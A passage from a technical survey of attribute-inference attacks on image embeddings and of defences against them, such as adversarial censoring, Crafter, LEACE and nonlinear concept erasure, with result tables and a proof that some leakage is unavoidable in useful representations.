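| FaceScrub: gender, identity | None | 98.77% | 33.65% | 1 |
| | Adversarial | 97.90% | 30.23% | 0.89 |
| | Information-theoretic | 97.66% | 10.61% | 0.29 |
| Places365: indoors or outdoors, scene type | None | 91.41% | 31.03% | 1 |
| | Adversarial | 90.84% | 12.56% | 0.38 |
| | Information-theoretic | 89.82% | 2.29% | 0.03 |
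| UTKFace: gender, race | None | 90.38% | 62.18% | 1 |
| | Adversarial | 90.15% | 53.28% | 0.55 |
| | Information-theoretic | 88.15% | 53.30% | 0.55 |
| PIPA: identity, whether two heads share a photograph | None | 77.34% | 87.95% | 1 |
| | Adversarial | 52.02% | 69.96% | 0.08 |
| | Information-theoretic | 29.64% | 82.02% | 0.70 |

On FaceScrub, adversarial training had little effect on either task accuracy or the attack's success. The information-theoretic method removed most of the attack's advantage and lowered gender accuracy by about one point, but the attack still identified the right person more than seven times as often as the majority baseline. On PIPA, most of the leak remained even though the same method removed most of the task accuracy.

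The R of 0.03 for Places365 may be too low. Song and Shmatikov give a majority baseline of 1.37%, but they also report using 200 images of each of the 365 scene types, which would make the baseline about 0.27%. R would then be 0.07.

Which layer the data holder censors also matters. In a partitioned service, a phone with little computing power runs only the first few layers, so the data holder has to censor an early one. When Song and Shmatikov censored the first layer of the FaceScrub network with γ = 1, gender accuracy fell by 45 points, to the level of always guessing the more common gender. Censoring the last layer lowered it by less than one point. With γ = 0.5, censoring the first layer lowered accuracy by only 1.66 points, so the loss depends heavily on the weight γ.

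Censoring the last layer doesn't protect the earlier ones, which matters if the attacker has the whole model and can retrain it. When the last layer was censored at γ = 1, models that reused the first three layers identified people 5.59 points more accurately than models trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

### When stronger censoring did not help

Increasing γ should hide more of s but reduce task accuracy. On FaceScrub, it did reduce task accuracy, but identity inference fell only slightly or not at all. On UTKFace, a larger γ made race easier to infer. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the simulated attacker may overpower the training process, making censoring counterproductive. The objective's lack of a lower limit could contribute to this. With a large γ, steering D towards wrong answers improves the encoder's objective a lot, and doing so consistently requires encoding people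 of different races differently. A new classifier can learn to infer race from those differences.

The information-theoretic method has two weights. Increasing κ, the penalty on all information about the image, reduced the attack's success, but some models then failed to learn their task. Increasing λ, the other weight, also stopped the models from learning the task on UTKFace and FaceScrub, and it didn't make s harder to infer. According to Song and Shmatikov, the reward for rebuilding the image outweighed the other terms, so e kept a lot of information about x.

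### A new attacker against a finished encoder

D's failure at the end of training doesn't show that e hides s, because the encoder keeps changing while D learns. Suppose the third number in e varies with race and D has learned to use it. The encoder's next updates make that number constant, but the seventh number begins to vary with race instead. If training stops before D discovers this, D fails even though e still reveals race.

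A real attacker can train a new classifier after the encoder is fixed, for as long as necessary, and this raised the success rates in Wasif and colleagues' tests. The min-max objective would protect against this attacker only if D were the best possible attacker at every step, but in practice D has a fixed size and gets a limited number of updates.

The new classifier also has to be strong enough to detect the attribute if it remains in the representation. In 2017, Xie and colleagues tested their censored representations with logistic regression, a linear method weaker than the network they had trained against. Song and Shmatikov used the same architecture for the later attacker as for the simulated one, and inferred the sensitive attribute much more often than Xie and colleagues had.

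Song and Shmatikov then tried a stronger attack, which they call de-censoring. The attacker trains another model, without censoring, to recognise s in the auxiliary images. A small network learns to convert censored representations into approximations of that model's representations, which makes any remaining information about s easier to use. The attack classifier then works on the converted representations.

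| Sensitive attribute | No censoring, ordinary attack | Adversarial, ordinary attack | Adversarial, de-censoring | Information-theoretic, ordinary attack | Information-theoretic, de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub: identity | 33.65% | 30.23% | 40.37% | 10.61% | 16.40% |
| Places365: scene type | 31.03% | 12.56% | 19.71% | 2.29% | 3.10% |
| UTKFace: race | 62.18% | 53.28% | 59.38% | 53.30% | 54.31% |

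For adversarial training on FaceScrub, the paper prints an increase of 12.24 points, but its own success rates differ by 10.14.

The rate of 40.37% is higher than the 33.65% for the uncensored encoder, which would make R 1.21. This is probably because the attack on uncensored representations was weaker, since Song and Shmatikov report only the ordinary attack for those. We can't tell how much adversarial training hid without applying the same conversion to both sets of representations.

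De-censoring helped less against the information-theoretic method. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the penalty on I(e; x), which removes information about the image in general and so leaves less for de-censoring to recover.

### Hiding sex from a face recognition system

An attribute such as sex is harder to hide in a face recognition system, because the permitted task is to recognise the person, and sex helps distinguish one person from another. Osorio-Roig and colleagues tested two ways of hiding sex in face embeddings. PFRNet is a network that learns to separate information about sex from information about identity. PE-MIU, which needs no training, cuts each embedding into small blocks and shuffles them at random. The system then compares embeddings in a way that allows for the shuffling.

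Both methods kept recognition accurate. On the LFW collection, the equal error rate (where the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal) rose only from 0.80% to 1.38% with PFRNet and from 0.55% to 0.64% with PE-MIU. Osorio-Roig and colleagues saw this retained accuracy as a weakness. Face recognition systems tend to give two strangers a higher similarity score if they are the same sex, and a protected system that ranks faces in much the same way as an unprotected one should keep this tendency.

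Their similarity attack uses this tendency to infer sex from the closest labelled faces. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers, one nearest-neighbour and several support vector machines, on the protected embeddings. The attacker's photographs always came from a different collection than the target's, with equal numbers of men and women. The table averages over these pairings of collections, using the best ordinary classifier for each.

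| Protection | Original embeddings, ordinary classifier | Protected embeddings, ordinary classifier | Protected embeddings, similarity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | 93.5% | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| PE-MIU | 93.5% | 62.8% | 89.0% |

How well PE-MIU appears to hide the attribute depends on the attack used to test it. With 50% as the floor, R is 0.29 for ordinary classifiers and 0.90 for the similarity attack. The gap is probably due to PE-MIU's shuffling of blocks within the embedding. An ordinary classifier relies on each position having a fixed meaning, while the similarity attack uses the system's own comparison, which still works after the blocks move.

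PFRNet's protection was already weak against ordinary classifiers. Osorio-Roig and colleagues conclude that such classifiers can't reliably predict sex, but the average accuracies they cite, 65.22% for PFRNet and 52.37% for PE-MIU, match the results of the weakest classifier they tried. When the attacker used CelebA photographs against PFRNet, another classifier, a support vector machine, was right 86.0% of the time, compared with about 73% for the similarity attack.

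### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Some defences train the encoder against a decoder that tries to rebuild the photograph. *Crafter* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compares a new defence with several others by measuring how often a face recognition network identifies the right person from the rebuilt face. This rate measures identity leakage through reconstruction, and it can differ from the success rate of a classifier that works directly on e.

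Crafter leaves the encoder unchanged and adjusts each representation before the phone sends it. It simulates an attacker who rebuilds the face from the representation, and changes the representation until the rebuilt face looks like an average face that belongs to nobody. It also keeps the representation close to its original value so that the permitted task still works.

Wang and colleagues tested each defence against fixed attackers, which don't adjust to it, and adaptive attackers, which do. The main adaptive attacker runs other people's photographs through the defence and keeps training the decoder on the results. Disco, an older defence, removes the parts of the representation that help a decoder most. Without any protection, the identification rate on LFW photographs was 93%. With Disco, the fixed attacker identified none of the faces, while the adaptive attacker identified 47% to 63%,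 depending on the strength of the protection. Against Crafter, further training left the success rate about the same or lowered it.

Wang and colleagues call protection that works only against fixed attackers "false security". They say Crafter resists adaptive attackers because every protected representation leads to an average face unrelated to the real one, so training a decoder to recover real faces from these representations teaches it little that applies to new people.

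A different adaptive attack worked at first. Crafter's changes are partly random, so an attacker who receives the same batch of photographs several times can average the representations and cancel some of them out. On CelebA at a medium setting, averaging five copies raised the identification rate from 8.59% to 20.31%. Shuffling the photographs within each batch reduced the rate to 0%, because the attacker then averaged representations of different people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced attack might still succeed.

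One of their tests is closer to attribute inference. The attacker trains a classifier on unprotected representations labelled with identities, then runs it on Crafter's altered ones. The classifier identified the right person in 17.97% of cases at the same medium setting, about twice the rate for rebuilt faces. An informed attacker would train the classifier on altered representations and might do better. Wang and colleagues exclude such attackers because their work focuses on victims whose labelled photographs the attacker doesn't have. That is reasonable for an unknown customer's identity, but not for race or sex, because the attacker can train the classifier on labelled photographs of strangers.

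Crafter is also slow. It took 27 to 54 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, which would be a long wait on a phone.

### Why some attributes are harder to hide

The same method can hide one attribute well and fail on another. Zhang and colleagues ran adversarial training on 22 pairs of a task label and a sensitive attribute in CelebA and LFW photographs, such as smiling and sex, or heavy makeup and sex. They trained a new classifier on each finished encoder's output and measured leakage by a formula equivalent to R, with random guessing as the floor. The test photographs contained every combination of y and s equally often, so an attacker couldn't infer s from y.

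They consider two ways in which attributes can be related. The first is how they occur together in the training data. For two yes-or-no attributes, let q be the share of photographs in which both are present or both are absent. The measure of association is

1 − 4q(1 − q).

One measure of the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the task attribute is 0 if the two agree in half of the photographs, and 1 if they always agree or always disagree. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the training data to vary this number, values up to about 0.3 made little difference to task accuracy. Above 0.4, task accuracy fell sharply and more of the sensitive attribute leaked. If most people with heavy makeup in the training data are women, the encoder can learn to predict makeup partly from sex, so hiding sex also removes information it uses to predict makeup.

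A data holder can correct such an imbalance by choosing the training photographs differently. The second relationship remains even in balanced data, because two attributes may depend on the same visual features. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues first trained an encoder whose numbers were meant to be independent of one another, and then trained a simple classifier on it for each attribute. If W_y and W_s are the weights that the two classifiers give to those numbers, the measure is

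(W_y · W_s) / ‖W_y‖².

The measure is high when both classifiers rely on the same features. It was about 0.7 for heavy makeup and sex. When Zhang and colleagues gave the task and privacy equal weight, task accuracy for this pair fell by about 10%, and much more information about sex remained than when the task was to detect smiling.

Across the pairs, the correlation between this overlap and R was about 0.58. That supports the explanation, but 22 pairs that share many of the same attributes aren't enough to estimate the strength of the relationship precisely. The measure was also above 0.6 for smiling and heavy makeup, which have no obvious connection. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a difference between human and machine perception, though it could also mean that the encoder's numbers were less independent than intended.

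These results compare attributes rather than groups of people. Kabir and colleagues studied attacks that use a model's confidence scores and found that a group's vulnerability is closely related to how strongly the sensitive attribute and the model's output are correlated within that group. They also designed attacks that target the most exposed groups. Anyone testing a censored encoder could check whether some groups are more exposed than others by calculating R separately for each group.

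### A second identity model for medical images

Adversarial training can also produce a new image instead of a representation. A network alters a medical scan so that an identity model no longer recognises the patient, while a second model checks that the medical content stays the same. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantics versus Identity*, argue that these goals conflict because much of the anatomy that supports a diagnosis also identifies the patient. They propose separating the two goals:

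1. An identity model finds the parts of the image that matter most for recognising the patient, and the program covers them. Covering more of the image gives stronger protection.
2. A medical foundation model extracts features from the original image. A learned filter removes those that help to predict the patient's identity.
3. A diffusion model creates a complete new image from the covered image and the remaining medical features.

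The filter is necessary because the medical features also identify patients. Tian and colleagues estimated that about 44% of the information in these features was related to identity for chest X-rays and 55% for retinal photographs. When they left out the filter, the rate of correct matches rose by about 15 percentage points at similar diagnostic performance.

They used one identity model, a vision transformer, to guide the training of the protection methods, and another with a different architecture, VisionMamba, to test the results. This meant a method couldn't do well on the test just by fooling the model used in its training.

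Tian and colleagues compared methods at settings where the test model still recognised 10% of the protected images. For diagnosis, an image counted as recognised if the closest image in the database came from the right patient. For outlining, it counted if the model rated the protected image and its original as similar enough to match. ID-Adv trains against a fixed identity model, while Privacy-Net updates the identity model during training. The Dice score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the outlines of abnormalities overlap with the correct ones.

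| Protection | Chest X-rays: diagnosis (AUROC) | Chest X-rays: outlining (Dice) | Retinal photographs: diagnosis (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.848 | 0.53 | 0.815 |
| Blur | 0.605 | 0.08 | 0.448 |
| ID-Adv | 0.618 | 0.22 | 0.563 |
| Privacy-Net | 0.595 | 0.16 | 0.526 |
| New method | 0.737 | 0.28 | 0.652 |

For diagnosis from chest X-rays, the two adversarial methods performed about as poorly as a simple blur. On the other two tasks, they did better than the blur but worse than the new method. The researchers rebuilt the competing methods themselves and gave Privacy-Net a different training goal, so it may perform better in its original form.

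Tests with a second identity model show that the protection transfers to another recogniser. But that model was trained on ordinary images, so the 10% in these comparisons is only a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

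## Removing an attribute from finished embeddings

A hospital that uses someone else's pretrained encoder may be unable to retrain it, as censoring requires. Concept erasure changes the finished embeddings instead. The data holder uses examples with known s (the fitting data) to calculate a transformation, applies it to every embedding and releases only the transformed embeddings.

### Giving two groups the same average

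In the chest X-ray release, y is pneumothorax and s is a chest tube. Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the image shows pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the image shows a tube and 0 otherwise. On a graph, every image is at one of the four corners of a square.

Deleting the second number would not make the two groups alike. With the real counts, the first number averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one, so it still gives a clue to s. The groups' average embeddings are (0.88, 1) and (0.11, 0), and the direction from one to the other is (0.77, 1). To remove the difference, the data holder slides every point along this direction until all the points lie on a single line. A point's position on that line depends only on

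first number − 0.77 × second number.

| Image | Original embedding | Number that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax, no tube | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | (1, 0) | 1 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | (0, 1) | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax, tube | (1, 1) | 0.23 |

The remaining number now averages 0.11 in both groups. But each kind of image still has its own value, so anyone who knows the table can tell that an image with a value of −0.77 or 0.23 shows a tube.

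Linear guardedness is a limited form of protection for s. Embeddings linearly guard s if no linear predictor of s has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. A linear predictor is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding plus a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that embeddings linearly guard s exactly when the average embedding is the same for every value of s.

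One half of the proof is short. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss for the group's average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction for the group's average embedding. If all groups have the same average embedding, that prediction is the same for every group, so the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

### The LEACE formula

Many transformations equalise the averages, including one that replaces every embedding with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear transformation that does so with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings:

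r(e) = e − W⁻¹ Q W (e − μ).

- r(e) is the erased embedding.
- μ is the average embedding in the fitting data.
- W is the whitening matrix, Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction.
- Q is a projection that keeps only the part of a whitened embedding along the direction W · Cov(e, s), where Cov(e, s) lists the covariance of each number in e with s.

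The formula subtracts the average, whitens the result, picks out the part that varies with s, undoes the whitening and subtracts that part from e. If Σ has no inverse, the formula uses a pseudoinverse instead. For a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE removes a single direction, however many dimensions the embedding has.

### A test that LEACE always passes

A common way to check an eraser is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, to predict s from the erased embeddings, and to count an AUROC near 0.5 as success. If the probe is trained on the data used to fit LEACE, the AUROC is guaranteed to be exactly 0.5. LEACE makes the groups' average embeddings equal on that data, so the probe can't lower its loss by using the embeddings, and once fully trained it gives every image the same score.

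The result shows only that the software did the calculation correctly. The probe would also score 0.5 in the two-number example, where a simple lookup table identifies every tube. Linear guardedness doesn't prevent a linear score from ranking people well, because it only limits how far a linear predictor can reduce the average loss. In the example, sorting the images by the remaining number gives an AUROC of 0.78.

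The guarantee is also weaker for people outside the fitting data. The data holder estimates each group's average from a limited sample, so a small difference between the groups remains in new data. This difference is larger when the embeddings have many dimensions and the fitting data include few examples of one group.

### Attacks on erased face embeddings

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA with 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, using one as y and the other as s. These attributes are only stand-ins for secrets, but the strength of association varies widely between pairs, with |β| from 0 to 0.68. The four encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. MAE learned by filling in missing parts of images. Each encoder produces 768 numbers per image, and the researchers did not retrain any of them.

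They explored their ideas using data from a fifth of the people in the collection, and opened the data for the other 8,142 only after fixing their hypotheses. For the main experiment, they divided these 8,142 people into five groups and used each group in turn for testing. Each time, they assigned 80% of the people in the other four groups to the data holder, to fit the eraser and train classifiers for y, and 20% to the attacker. No person's photographs appeared in more than one part.

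The linear attacker used logistic regression, and the nonlinear attacker used a neural network with two hidden layers. Both trained on erased embeddings, as an informed attacker would. The table shows average AUROCs over the 85 pairs, with the range across encoders.

| Attack after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the fitting data | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Nonlinear, on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

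LEACE worked almost as intended against linear attackers but barely hindered the neural network. When the attacker also knew y, the conditional AUROC after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage remained.

### A release that passes two checks and still leaks

For the chest X-rays, He and colleagues used RAD-DINO as the main encoder and compared it with DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder trained on images and text. None of the three has this collection in its documented training data. The researchers again kept all of each patient's images in the same part of the split.

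After LEACE, the linear probe scored 0.5 on the fitting data for every encoder. An attacker with only the RAD-DINO embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.804. This is below the imputation ceiling of 0.886, the best AUROC achievable from the diagnosis alone. A hospital that relied on these two checks would conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

But the conditional AUROC, which compares only patients with the same diagnosis, was still 0.771, down from 0.870. This is far higher than chance would explain, because nearly all attacks scored below 0.58 when the researchers shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis. Even the linear attacker scored 0.606 when given the diagnosis.

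### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

LEACE is a global eraser, which means it makes the average embedding over everyone in the data the same for each value of the sensitive attribute s. Task-conditional linear guardedness instead requires these averages to be equal among people with the same task label y. He and colleagues proved that when y and s are associated, embeddings that meet both conditions have no linear task signal, meaning their averages for y = 0 and y = 1 are the same.

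1. Take any linear score calculated from the released embeddings. Under task-conditional guardedness, its average depends only on the diagnosis. Call it a without pneumothorax and b with it.
2. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of the others. The score therefore averages a + 0.88(b − a) with a tube and a + 0.11(b − a) without one.
3. These averages differ by 0.77(b − a), or β(b − a) in general.
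4. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, a must equal b, and the score can't separate the diagnoses on average.

A globally guarded release that stays useful to linear classifiers must therefore leak s within at least one diagnosis. In the two-number example, the remaining number still rises by 1 with pneumothorax, but a tube lowers it by 0.77 to cancel the association between tubes and pneumothorax. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can detect the tube from that shift.

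The shift also makes the permitted task harder. A patient with pneumothorax and a tube has a value of 0.23, close to the 0 of a patient with neither. The same happened with the real embeddings. Before erasure, a linear classifier distinguished treated pneumothorax from images with neither condition with an AUROC of 0.949, probably in part because it recognised the tube. After LEACE, the AUROC fell to 0.614. For untreated pneumothorax, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808.

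A data holder can estimate this cost in advance. Let A be the classifier's AUROC among patients with the same tube status. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, with equal gaps between the diagnoses, the predicted AUROC for treated pneumothorax is

Φ((1 − β) Φ⁻¹(A)),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. With A = 0.886 and β = 0.77, this gives 0.61, close to the measured value. The close match is partly luck. The researchers' fuller calculation, which allows the gaps to differ, put the loss of task AUROC from pairs with different tube status at 0.146, while the measured loss was 0.128.

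Performance dropped mainly for linear classifiers. Over all the images, their AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the averages separately for each value of y. It uses the same formula, but Q keeps the part of the embedding along two directions, W · Cov(e, s | y = 0) and W · Cov(e, s | y = 1). In the two-number example, both directions point along the second number, so the method deletes that number and leaves the diagnosis intact.

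The data holder needs both y and s for the data used to fit the transformation, but can then apply it to new embeddings without knowing either. However, global guardedness no longer holds, because linear classifiers can again infer s through its association with y, which the recipient is entitled to know.

The table shows AUROCs for the RAD-DINO embeddings. Each attack figure is for whichever attacker did better on validation data, except in the row for the linear attacker.

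| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Conditional attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Conditional attack, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Predicting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Predicting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The new method cut the linear task loss from 0.176 to 0.042, with about the same conditional leakage as LEACE. Its score in the first row is higher, which would look worse in an ordinary audit, but most of the difference comes from what can already be inferred from the diagnosis. With the other two encoders, it also removed about three quarters of the linear task loss, though conditional leakage rose slightly, by 0.025 and 0.023.

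Task-conditional LEACE didn't help against linear attackers here, probably because each fit included only about 100 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. A hospital that knows s for every patient in the release can avoid this problem by fitting the eraser to the embeddings it releases. In an exploratory test, the linear attacker then did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnosis groups. A neural network still reached a conditional AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.740 after LEACE fitted in the same way. The test didn't measure the effect on the permitted task.

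The evidence from CelebA is weaker. The researchers had predicted that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the linear task loss from pairs of images that differ in s. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but after correction for twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the preset limit of 0.05, so the hypothesis failed. The other half of the prediction, that conditional leakage would not rise noticeably, held.

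The labels in most of the CelebA pairs were only weakly associated, and the theory predicts little benefit for those pairs. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, the loss fell by about two thirds. In the third with the weakest, it rose very slightly, presumably because the method removes two directions instead of one. This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for using the method in practice still comes mainly from one pair of labels from one hospital, and the researchers had explored that hospital's data before fixing their hypotheses.

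### A defence that adds information

Orthogonalisation uses each patient's own value of s to predict each number in the embedding by regression, then subtracts the prediction. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) reported that this lowered the AUROC for inferring sex from chest X-ray embeddings from 0.979 to 0.507. The subtraction gives both sexes the same average embedding, so a linear probe would score about 0.5 even if the embeddings still revealed sex in other ways.

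He and colleagues repeated the method with chest tubes and attacked the results with a neural network that also knew the diagnosis. Conditional AUROC rose for all three encoders:

| Encoder | Original | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

Suppose an embedding contained only the diagnosis, coded as 0 or 1, and so revealed nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis implies. Orthogonalisation would subtract 0.77 from this number for every patient with a tube, changing 0 to −0.77 and 1 to 0.23. Anyone with the released embeddings could then identify every patient with a tube, which was impossible with the originals. This is consistent with the earlier result for sex, because the damage depends on how strongly s and y are associated.

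### Choosing a linear eraser

LEACE suits a data holder who wants to stop linear models from using s at all, for example to keep a hiring model from relying on sex. It also suits releases where the recipients' task is unknown or has little to do with s. Task-conditional LEACE is a better fit when the release permits only one task, that task is strongly associated with s, and every combination of y and s has enough examples.

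*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents a variant that is globally guarded but keeps the covariance between the embeddings and y. It does not resolve the conflict, because the linear task signal it keeps is what makes conditional leakage unavoidable. An unregularised linear model retrained on the erased embeddings makes the same predictions as it would after LEACE. In the chest X-ray tests, results for retrained linear models differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009. The variant may still help a recipient who wants to keep using an existing classifier.

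None of these methods is suitable on its own if the attacker can train a neural network.

### Erasers for nonlinear attackers

Nonlinear erasers aim to make the erased embedding statistically independent of s, so that no classifier using only the embedding could predict s better than by guessing. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, describe this as "largely an open problem". Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a smaller set of directions in which the whole distribution of embeddings, not just the average, looks the same for every value of s, and discards everything outside those directions.

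LEOPARD was tested on text embeddings of short biographies, with profession as the attribute to preserve (y) and gender as the attribute to remove (s). Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, a neural network's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, but accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With only 50 dimensions kept, accuracy was 54.1% on both.

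*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that removes an attribute in repeated small steps. Each step trains a network to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with a suitable choice of functions, is zero only if two variables are independent. The method reduced the performance of attacks on several kinds of text embedding to near the majority baseline.

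Erasing s reduced accuracy on y more when y and s were associated. In one test, y was the sentiment of a tweet and s was the author's race, inferred from dialect. When both groups were equally common in each sentiment class, erasing until the attack on race was right 55% of the time lowered sentiment accuracy only slightly, from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one group made up 80% of one sentiment class and 20% of the other, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to less accurate estimates of dependence. Another possible explanation is that making the embeddings independent of s conflicts with keeping the information that predicts y.

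Their experiments also show that a nonlinear test can easily mislead. After a simpler, one-step version of the eraser, neural networks predicted s no better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had still been there, but in a form that was hard to learn from. *TEMPER* (2026), on face recognition embeddings, similarly warns that an eraser that defeats one nonlinear attacker may fail against others.

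Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that compresses e into a code and a decoder that rebuilds e from the code and s together. Because the decoder receives s separately, the code doesn't need to contain s, and an HSIC penalty discourages dependence between the two. Their theoretical guarantee is that if the decoder rebuilds e perfectly and the code is independent of s in the whole population, the code alone reveals nothing about s and keeps all the other information in e.

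Training on a finite sample can't ensure either condition. The theory also assumes that everything worth keeping in e is independent of s, which isn't true of pneumothorax and chest tubes. On the biographies, though, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at about 56%. At that gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels.

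*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) gives a different method, which guarantees perfect erasure if the embeddings have finitely many possible values and the data holder knows their exact distribution. A small sample may not be enough to estimate that distribution.

Even a perfect eraser of this kind would not solve the hospital's problem. He and colleagues extend their proof from averages to whole distributions. They show that if y and s are associated, an attacker who knows y can learn something about s from any embedding that is independent of s but still informative about y. The hospital would need a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis, which their paper does not provide. Until one exists, they recommend controls outside the embeddings, such as restricted access and data use agreements.

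## Whether a useful representation can reveal nothing else

Censoring and erasure hide attributes that the data holder has named in advance. Some researchers have pursued a more ambitious goal, a representation that serves its task and reveals nothing else about the image. The idea comes from computer security, where Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 for least privilege, meaning that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. Stadler and colleagues gave this goal its first precise definition for machine learning, then proved that useful representations often can't meet it.

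### Strict and conditional least privilege

In the strict version, e must not help an attacker infer any attribute except y. No useful representation meets this standard. For example, if e reveals that a customer's hair is grey, it also reveals that she is probably not 20.

The weaker version permits whatever y implies, which Stadler and colleagues call fundamental leakage. For every attribute s, it limits the ratio

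P(best guess of s from e and y is right) / P(best guess of s from y alone is right).

A ratio of 1 means that e adds nothing to y, though y itself may reveal more than people expect. In LFWA+, a set of labelled face photographs, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so a service that rates people's attractiveness also gets some information about their sex. It is infeasible to list every attribute that a task label reveals, so Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers test the most sensitive ones and tell users the results.

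### Why some attribute must leak

The theorem compares this leakage ratio with the usefulness of e:

U = P(best guess of y from e is right) / P(most common y).

The theorem's most demanding premise is that every image could carry every task label, even if some combinations are very unlikely. This is realistic when labels are subjective, such as "smiling", or when labellers make mistakes. The theorem also counts every attribute as sensitive, including artificial ones that are partly random. Under these premises, at least one attribute has a leakage ratio of U or more, so if e doubles the success rate on the task, it at least doubles an attacker's success rate on at least one other attribute.

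The proof has three steps:

1. For each value of e, take the highest probability with which any image produces it. Add these up to get K = Σₑ maxₓ P(e | x). Issa and colleagues had already proved that K is the largest factor by which e can improve guesses about any attribute.
2. An attacker who knows y needs to consider only the images that could carry that label. Every image could, so none drops out and K stays the same.
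3. The representation can help to predict y only through the image, so P(y, e) ≤ P(y) × maxₓ P(e | x). Adding this up over all values of e shows that U can't exceed K.

A small example shows what kind of attribute leaks. Suppose there are only two equally common pictures, one of a dark-haired person and one of a blond person. Let e be the hair colour in the picture and y the colour that labellers record, which is wrong 10% of the time. A guess at y is right 90% of the time with e and 50% of the time without it, so U is 1.8. K is 2 because each picture always produces its own value of e.

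Now suppose every customer has a code, which is a random number from 1 to 9 if the label is right and 10 if it is wrong. An attacker who knows only the label finds all ten codes equally likely and guesses correctly 10% of the time. An attacker who also has e can see whether the label matches the picture. If it doesn't, the code must be 10, and if it does, the attacker guesses one of the other nine. This attacker succeeds 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20% of the time, twice the rate without e.

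### When the image settles the label

This attribute is contrived, and it leaks only because e reveals labelling errors. The table repeats the calculation for rarer errors, with more codes so that all codes stay equally likely. The last column gives the average information that e adds to y.

| Labelling errors | U | Code guessed from y | Code guessed from y and e | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
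| 10% | 1.8 | 10% | 20% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 1.98 | 1% | 2% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 1.998 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.01 bits |
| None | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

As errors become rarer, the attacker's success rate still doubles, but the absolute gain shrinks towards zero. Stadler and colleagues' measure scores a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% the same as a rise from 50% to 100%, so the theorem sets no minimum for the harm.

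Stadler and colleagues prove that if the image fully determines y, so that y can be predicted without error, a representation can be useful and reveal nothing beyond y. The simplest such representation is y itself, in which case the phone sends only the word "blond". This helps little with model partitioning, because there the phone can't compute y.

Whether a label is uncertain also depends on what the customer has agreed to reveal. A human labeller's opinion of a photograph is uncertain, but a fixed model always gives the same prediction for the same photograph. If that prediction counts as y, the theorem's premise fails and perfect conditional least privilege is possible again. Stadler and colleagues leave open the cases in between, in which some images rule out some labels.

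### Hiding one named attribute

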